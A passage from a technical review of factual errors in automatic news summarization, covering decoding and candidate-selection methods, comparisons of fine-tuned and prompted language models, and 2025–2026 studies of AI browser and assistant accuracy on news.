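The entity rule cut the share of XSum summaries with an outside entity by more than half, to 21.5%. Selecting among the same candidates could not lower the share further, because the rule picks a candidate without outside entities whenever there is one. For about a fifth of the articles, all 77 candidates must therefore have contained at least one.

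The rule lowered ROUGE-1 by five points on XSum, partly because the reference summaries also contain outside names, meaning names that aren't in the article. It also rejects correct additions, such as a politician's first name, and favors vague summaries with few names. It can't detect when a name from the article is used in the wrong role. When Akani and colleagues checked 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by hand, annotators considered 71% of the outside entities hallucinated and about 10% of the entities from the article incorrectly used.

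The human check of the rule itself is weak. Two annotators labeled the entities in summaries of ten XSum articles. At first, one annotator found that the new rule raised the share of correctly used entities by about ten points over beam search, and the other found no difference. After they discussed their disagreements, the average share was 48.7% for beam search and 61.7% for the new rule.

Wan and colleagues ranked ten beam search candidates with a weighted combination of four automatic measures, tuned on human labels. This lowered the human-rated error rate on XSum from 56.5% to 50.5%, or 12 fewer summaries with errors out of 200, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar ranking setup took 0.77 seconds per summary, about twice as long as greedy decoding.

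### Choosing the candidate that agrees with the rest

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation, picks a candidate without consulting the article. The model generates a second set of summaries, $R$, which serve as substitute references. The method then selects the candidate that agrees best with them on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(y, r)$$

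Here $u$ is an automatic measure of how well two summaries agree. With 64 substitute references in the ferry example, a candidate with "Tuesday" would match the day in about 38 of them, and one with "Friday" in about 13. The method would therefore correct beam search's mistake, but it would keep the error if the model had given "Friday" a probability of 60%.

In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of consensus with a check against the article. They tested BART, PEGASUS, T5-large and Llama 3, with 16 candidates and 64 substitute references per article. Consensus made up 75% of the final score, and the other 25% came from FENICE or FIZZ, two programs that divide a summary into short claims and check each one against the article.

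The table shows the three fine-tuned models' average FIZZ scores when their candidate summaries came from sampling. These candidates were checked with FENICE during selection, so FIZZ is a separate, though similar, measure.

| Selection | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 39.4 |
| Consensus only | 26.2 | 47.3 |
| FENICE only | 28.8 | 55.8 |
| 75% consensus, 25% FENICE | 27.8 | 52.4 |

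Any selection is much better than taking a single sample, but checking against the article alone scored higher than the combination on both datasets. When the two programs swapped roles, the combination scored slightly higher on XSum (66.7 to 64.7), and there was almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail.

The combination's clearest advantage is on MENLI, which was also used to compute the consensus, so some of that gain is circular. On XSum, the average contradiction score improved from −31.15 to −20.36, where 0 is best. (The paper's text calls this an entailment score, but its results table lists it under contradiction.) MENLI also compares summaries with the references here, so it may be a poor measure of faithfulness on XSum.

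Soetedjo and colleagues also tried diverse beam search, which penalizes candidates for resembling one another. Its FIZZ score on XSum was 25.1 without any selection, close to the score from selecting among 16 samples. Adding selection raised the score to 27.5 but lowered ROUGE-L from 34.6 to 30.2.

The beam search averages may be unreliable because a length limit probably cut off T5-large's beam search summaries. These averaged about 21 tokens on both datasets, while the model's sampled CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 89. Truncation would also have affected the ROUGE and factuality scores.

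Crowd workers saw little difference between the methods when they rated the factuality of BART's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a five-point scale. The average was 4.79 without selection, 4.74 with consensus alone and 4.87 with consensus and FENICE. The gain of 0.08 over no selection is a total of 12 points across 150 ratings, which could easily be chance. BART already makes few errors on this dataset, and there were no human ratings for XSum, where there were more errors for selection to correct.

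The method also requires a lot of computation. Each article needs 80 generated summaries and 1,024 comparisons between them, and doubling both sets of summaries would quadruple the number of comparisons.

### Steering the model while it writes

Selecting among finished summaries can't help when every candidate is wrong, so some methods change how the summaries are generated. Narayan and colleagues proposed composition sampling for users who want several different summaries of an article. It uses FROST, a model from *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts* that first writes a list of the entities it will mention and then writes the summary. Composition sampling samples the list but writes the summary with beam search. In a restricted version, the list can contain only entities from the article.

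The table gives the human ratings for the same 50 hard articles per dataset.

| Method | XSum, out of 4 | CNN/DailyMail, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| Composition sampling | 2.37 | 3.45 |
| Restricted composition sampling | 2.75 | 3.89 |
| Beam search | 2.63 | 3.74 |
| Restricted beam search | 2.78 | 3.94 |

Choosing the wording without random sampling recovered about half of the faithfulness lost with nucleus sampling. Restricting the entities recovered the rest and made the sampled summaries slightly more faithful than those from ordinary beam search. When only one summary is needed, beam search with restricted entities does at least as well.

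The restriction makes the summaries somewhat less varied. Five attempts on XSum gave 3.5 different summaries on average, compared with 4.7 without the restriction and 5 with nucleus sampling. ROUGE-L on the full XSum test set was 39.8 for ordinary beam search, 37.0 for composition sampling and 35.9 for the restricted version.

Wan and colleagues' lookahead method checks where each word would lead. For each of the five most probable next words, the model completes the summary with greedy decoding, and an automatic measure $h$ scores the result against the article. The decoder then chooses words by

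$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_t \mid D) + \lambda\, h(\text{completed summary},\,D)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the faithfulness score. In the story about the cancer center, a decoder could use this to avoid "has been awarded" before the phrase forces it to invent a sum.

Lookahead had the lowest human-rated error rate on XSum, 43.5%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary beam search. Other workers chose its summaries as the most informative of the five methods on both datasets, although ROUGE-L fell from 37.1 to 35.3 on XSum. The summaries copied somewhat more from the articles. Wan and colleagues calculate that, in relative terms, abstractiveness fell by 7% and the share of error-free summaries rose by 30%.

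Lookahead's main drawback is that it is slow. It took 3 seconds per summary, nearly eight times as long as greedy decoding. To reduce this time, the researchers trained a second BART model on both the references and the summaries produced with lookahead. Using only greedy decoding, the new model took 0.49 seconds per summary. Its DAE error rate on XSum was 58.0%, compared with 52.5% for lookahead and 65.4% for the original model with greedy decoding.

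Ye and colleagues also did the extra work during training. They took the two most probable beam search summaries for each article and scored both with two automatic measures. They kept only the pairs where both measures favored the same summary, and trained the model to prefer that summary. BART's AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6, about the same as Llama's score before such training, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9.

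They also tested an older shortcut that skips the scoring and always treats the beam search summary as better than the greedy one. Training BART on these pairs lowered its AlignScore to 36.3, while training it on similar pairs ranked by the two measures raised it to 86.1. Beam search is more faithful than greedy decoding on average, but evidently not consistently enough to assume that its summary is the better one in every pair.

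## Comparison with prompted language models and news summarizers in public use

The high error rates on XSum could come from the difficulty of putting a news story into one sentence, or from fine-tuning models on XSum's reference summaries. Prompted language models help separate these causes because they summarize from a written instruction and don't need that fine-tuning. Researchers first compared prompted and fine-tuned models in 2022 and 2023, using versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

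### Readers' preferences in 2022

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested three systems on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. They chose articles from 2022 because GPT-3's training data might have included articles from older test sets. BRIO is a fine-tuned summarizer with separate versions for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization on both datasets. The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, received only the article and a request to summarize it in three sentences (CNN) or one (BBC).

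Three crowd workers per article chose the best and worst summaries based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. A majority picked GPT-3's summary as best for 57% of the BBC articles and BRIO's for 20%. BRIO's was the worst for 56%, and workers often said this was because it contained misleading or incorrect information. BRIO did better on the CNN articles, where its summary was the best for 36% and GPT-3's for 58%.

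These percentages aren't error rates. The researchers also had to alter some of BRIO's BBC summaries. The BBC articles in this test included their opening sentence, which XSum leaves out of its input. For about 30% of them, BRIO produced a useless summary, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues looked for a better candidate from beam search and, if there was none, deleted the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often produced factual errors. Some of the errors workers saw may therefore come from this repair. But BRIO needed it only because it had been trained on XSum to supply a missing introduction, which someone with the whole article doesn't need.

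Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read GPT-3's summaries. But DAE, an automatic checker used in several of the decoding experiments, gave GPT-3's CNN summaries an average probability of 0.67 of being factual, compared with 0.82 for PEGASUS. On XSum, GPT-3 scored higher, with 0.64 to PEGASUS's 0.36. DAE was trained with reference summaries as examples of correct text, so it may give lower scores to summaries in another style.

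### Faithfulness labels in 2023

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten language models with PEGASUS, BRIO and the reference summaries on 100 articles from each of the two datasets. Three crowd workers answered yes or no to whether each summary was faithful, and the table shows the average percentage of "yes" answers. "Instruct" models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues inferred their sizes from OpenAI's names for them.

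| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| References | 84 | 37 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 97 | 57 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 94 | 58 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), prompt only | 76 | 80 |
| Instruct Ada (350 million), prompt only | 88 | 81 |
| Instruct Davinci (175 billion), prompt only | 99 | 97 |
| Instruct Davinci, prompt and five examples | 98 | 77 |

On XSum, workers called 43% of PEGASUS's summaries unfaithful on average, but only 3% of Instruct Davinci's. The gap remains under majority rule. With three votes per summary, those averages mean that a majority called at least 14% of PEGASUS's summaries unfaithful, and at most about 5% of Instruct Davinci's. The workers also called 63% of the reference summaries unfaithful, so general leniency doesn't explain the low rate for Instruct Davinci. Decoding didn't favor the prompted models either, since they sampled at a temperature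 of 0.3 while PEGASUS and BRIO used beam search.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than model size. Even the small Instruct Ada model beat PEGASUS on XSum by 24 points, so size doesn't explain the gap. GPT-3 without instruction tuning often failed to follow instructions. One of its summaries contradicted the article by describing a £140,000 handbag as the most expensive in the world, then continued with a question about the article's main idea.

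Fine-tuned models don't always have high error rates. On CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS had an error rate of 3%, within two points of Instruct Davinci's and nine points lower than Instruct Ada's. That is far below the 24% or 27% that FRANK reports for BART, but the workers in the PEGASUS comparison judged whole summaries and may have overlooked errors in individual sentences.

The last row of the table is the best evidence against XSum's references. Zhang and colleagues put five training articles and their references in the prompt as examples. On XSum, this lowered Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 97% to 77%, half of the way to PEGASUS's score, although the model itself had not changed. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail lowered its faithfulness by only one point. The XSum result may overstate the harm done by a typical reference, because the example articles had only 50 to 150 tokens, and articles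 that short probably lack more of the facts in their references than articles of average length do.

Copying accounts for some of the prompted models' advantage. In the 2022 test, 42% of the word pairs in GPT-3's BBC summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 61% for BRIO. But when Dreyer and colleagues made an XSum-trained BART copy much more, only about 54% of its sentences were faithful. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to close a 40-point gap.

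The references' low scores also make it hard to say how good either kind of system could be. Zhang and colleagues point out that their results may underestimate fine-tuning, since nobody had trained these models on good summaries. They hired freelance writers to summarize some of the articles again, and annotators rated Instruct Davinci about as highly as the freelancers overall. On XSum, the rank correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness across the systems was −0.27, so systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful.

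### Summaries in web browsers

The largest body of evidence on current systems comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, published in July 2026. The researchers took political articles from 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, center and right. In February and March 2026, they used a script to open the articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and request a summary from each browser's built-in assistant. This yielded 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

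GPT-5.5 split the summaries into self-contained sentences and compared each with the article. A sentence counted as supported only if the article supported every fact in it. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 2.5% contradicted the article and 14.7% were unverifiable.

| Browser | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Unverifiable (%) | Summaries with every sentence supported (%) |
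|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 25.3 |
| Comet | 83.4 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| Chrome | 76.6 | 3.3 | 20.1 | 12.1 |

Edge has the best average, but Comet has far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. Comet's summaries may be shorter, or its errors may be concentrated in fewer summaries.

To validate the labels, two people independently labeled 269 sentences. They agreed on 87% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. After settling their disagreements, one labeled another 611 sentences alone. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels on 94% of all 880 sentences. This higher agreement doesn't show that the model is more reliable than the annotators, because one person supplied more than two-thirds of the labels alone and a second might have disagreed with some of them. But the overall error rate hardly depends on who did the labeling. The annotators put 18.5% of the sample's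 sentences in the two faulty classes, and the model put 17.2% there in the full data.

The researchers also sorted the 163 faulty sentences in the sample by cause:

| Cause | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Statement attributed to the wrong person or group | 11 | 40 |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 |
| Overstated or overinterpreted claim | – | 37 |
| Material from elsewhere on the web page | – | 19 |
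| Accurate background information | – | 19 |
| Correction of an error in the article | 1 | – |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 |

Many of these errors are small. One article mentioned countries with large "Russian minorities", which the summary changed to "Russian-speaking minorities". Another summary described the stock indexes Sensex and Nifty as Indian, which is true but not stated in the article. A third gave the correct title of Anthony Fauci's book, which counted as a contradiction because the article had given a chapter title instead. More seriously, a summary of Donald Trump's legal troubles included proceedings in Michigan that the article never mentioned.

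### Human-written and model summaries in 2026

The browser study has no human-written summaries for comparison. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only one of its five datasets, DiverseSumm, consists of general news, and each summary in that dataset covers several articles about the same event. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated the summaries of 200 such groups from 1 to 5. Their agreement on faithfulness was high (alpha = 0.78).

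The human summaries were more faithful, scoring 0.32 points above the average of the five models on a subset of 24 groups. Because the models might have seen those human summaries in training, Liu and colleagues had people write 24 new ones without AI tools, and the lead grew to 0.38 points. However, the workers rated the models' summaries slightly higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that asking people only which summary they prefer lets fluent writing hide such differences in faithfulness. This objection also applies to the 2022 preference test.

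Automatic checks of individual claims against the articles gave the same order, with 81.6% of claims supported in the human summaries and 73.7–76.3% in the models'. Neither the ratings nor these percentages show how many summaries contained an error. The study did not test a fine-tuned summarizer, so it can't show how much prompted models have improved on BART or PEGASUS. But it suggests that people still summarize news more faithfully than prompted models, at least when the people are asked to write a summary, which XSum's journalists were not.

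### The broadcasters' studies of AI assistants

News coverage of AI errors often cites much higher figures from public broadcasters. The BBC published a first study in February 2025, and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, extended it that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

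EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that 81% had a problem of some kind, large or small. The results across all the broadcasters can't be compared directly with the BBC's first study, but EBU and BBC compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds and found that the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

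These figures describe answers to questions, so they are not error rates for summaries. An assistant has to find, choose and correctly credit its sources, whereas a summarizer is given the article. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Even the 20% figure for accuracy includes outdated information, which would not count as an error in a faithful summary of an old article.

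The browser researchers present their results as more encouraging than the broadcasters', but the numbers alone don't support that, because the browser study's 82.8% is a share of sentences and the broadcasters counted whole answers. Averaged over the three browsers, 73.5% of summaries had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. That is well above the broadcasters' 45% and not far below their 81%, though the 73.5% includes small slips in wording that would rarely count as significant issues.

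### Which rates can be set beside the older ones

The table shows what each result has in common with the older counts.

| Result | Shared with older counts | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, preferences | Nothing | No labels for errors |
| Zhang and colleagues, faithfulness | Datasets; a yes or no for each summary | Averages the votes instead of requiring a majority or unanimity |
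| Browser summaries, by sentence | Unit of the FactCC data | A model applies the labels, and one unsupported detail is enough |
| Browser summaries, as a whole | Rule of FRANK and Falke: one bad sentence makes a summary faulty | About ten sentences per summary instead of one to four |
| Liu and colleagues, ratings | Five-point scale of SummEval | Several articles per summary |
| EBU, answers | Nothing | Different task, unit and rule |

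The browsers' error rates are close to those of older models, but the rates are not directly comparable. An average of 73.5% of the browsers' summaries were faulty, compared with 73.1% for BERTS2S on XSum, but the browsers wrote about ten sentences per summary and BERTS2S wrote one. Of the browsers' sentences, 17% were faulty, close to the 15% in the FactCC data, which came from much older models summarizing CNN/DailyMail articles. Those models copied heavily, though, and the people who labeled their sentences may not have counted small changes of wording as errors.

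In the browser study, the error rate depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. By the study's rule, 18.5% of the 880 sentences were faulty. Accepting accurate background, material from the rest of the page and the corrected book title lowers the rate to 14.1%. Counting only made-up claims and genuine contradictions lowers it to 3.0%.

The browser summaries differ most clearly from the XSum summaries in how often they contain made-up material. Nine of the 90 sampled browser summaries (10%) contained a made-up claim, while 57.5% of BERTS2S's XSum summaries contained an addition that the annotators did not unanimously judge true. The XSum category is broader because it includes additions that nobody could verify, but the browser summaries were about ten times as long, so they had more room for made-up claims.
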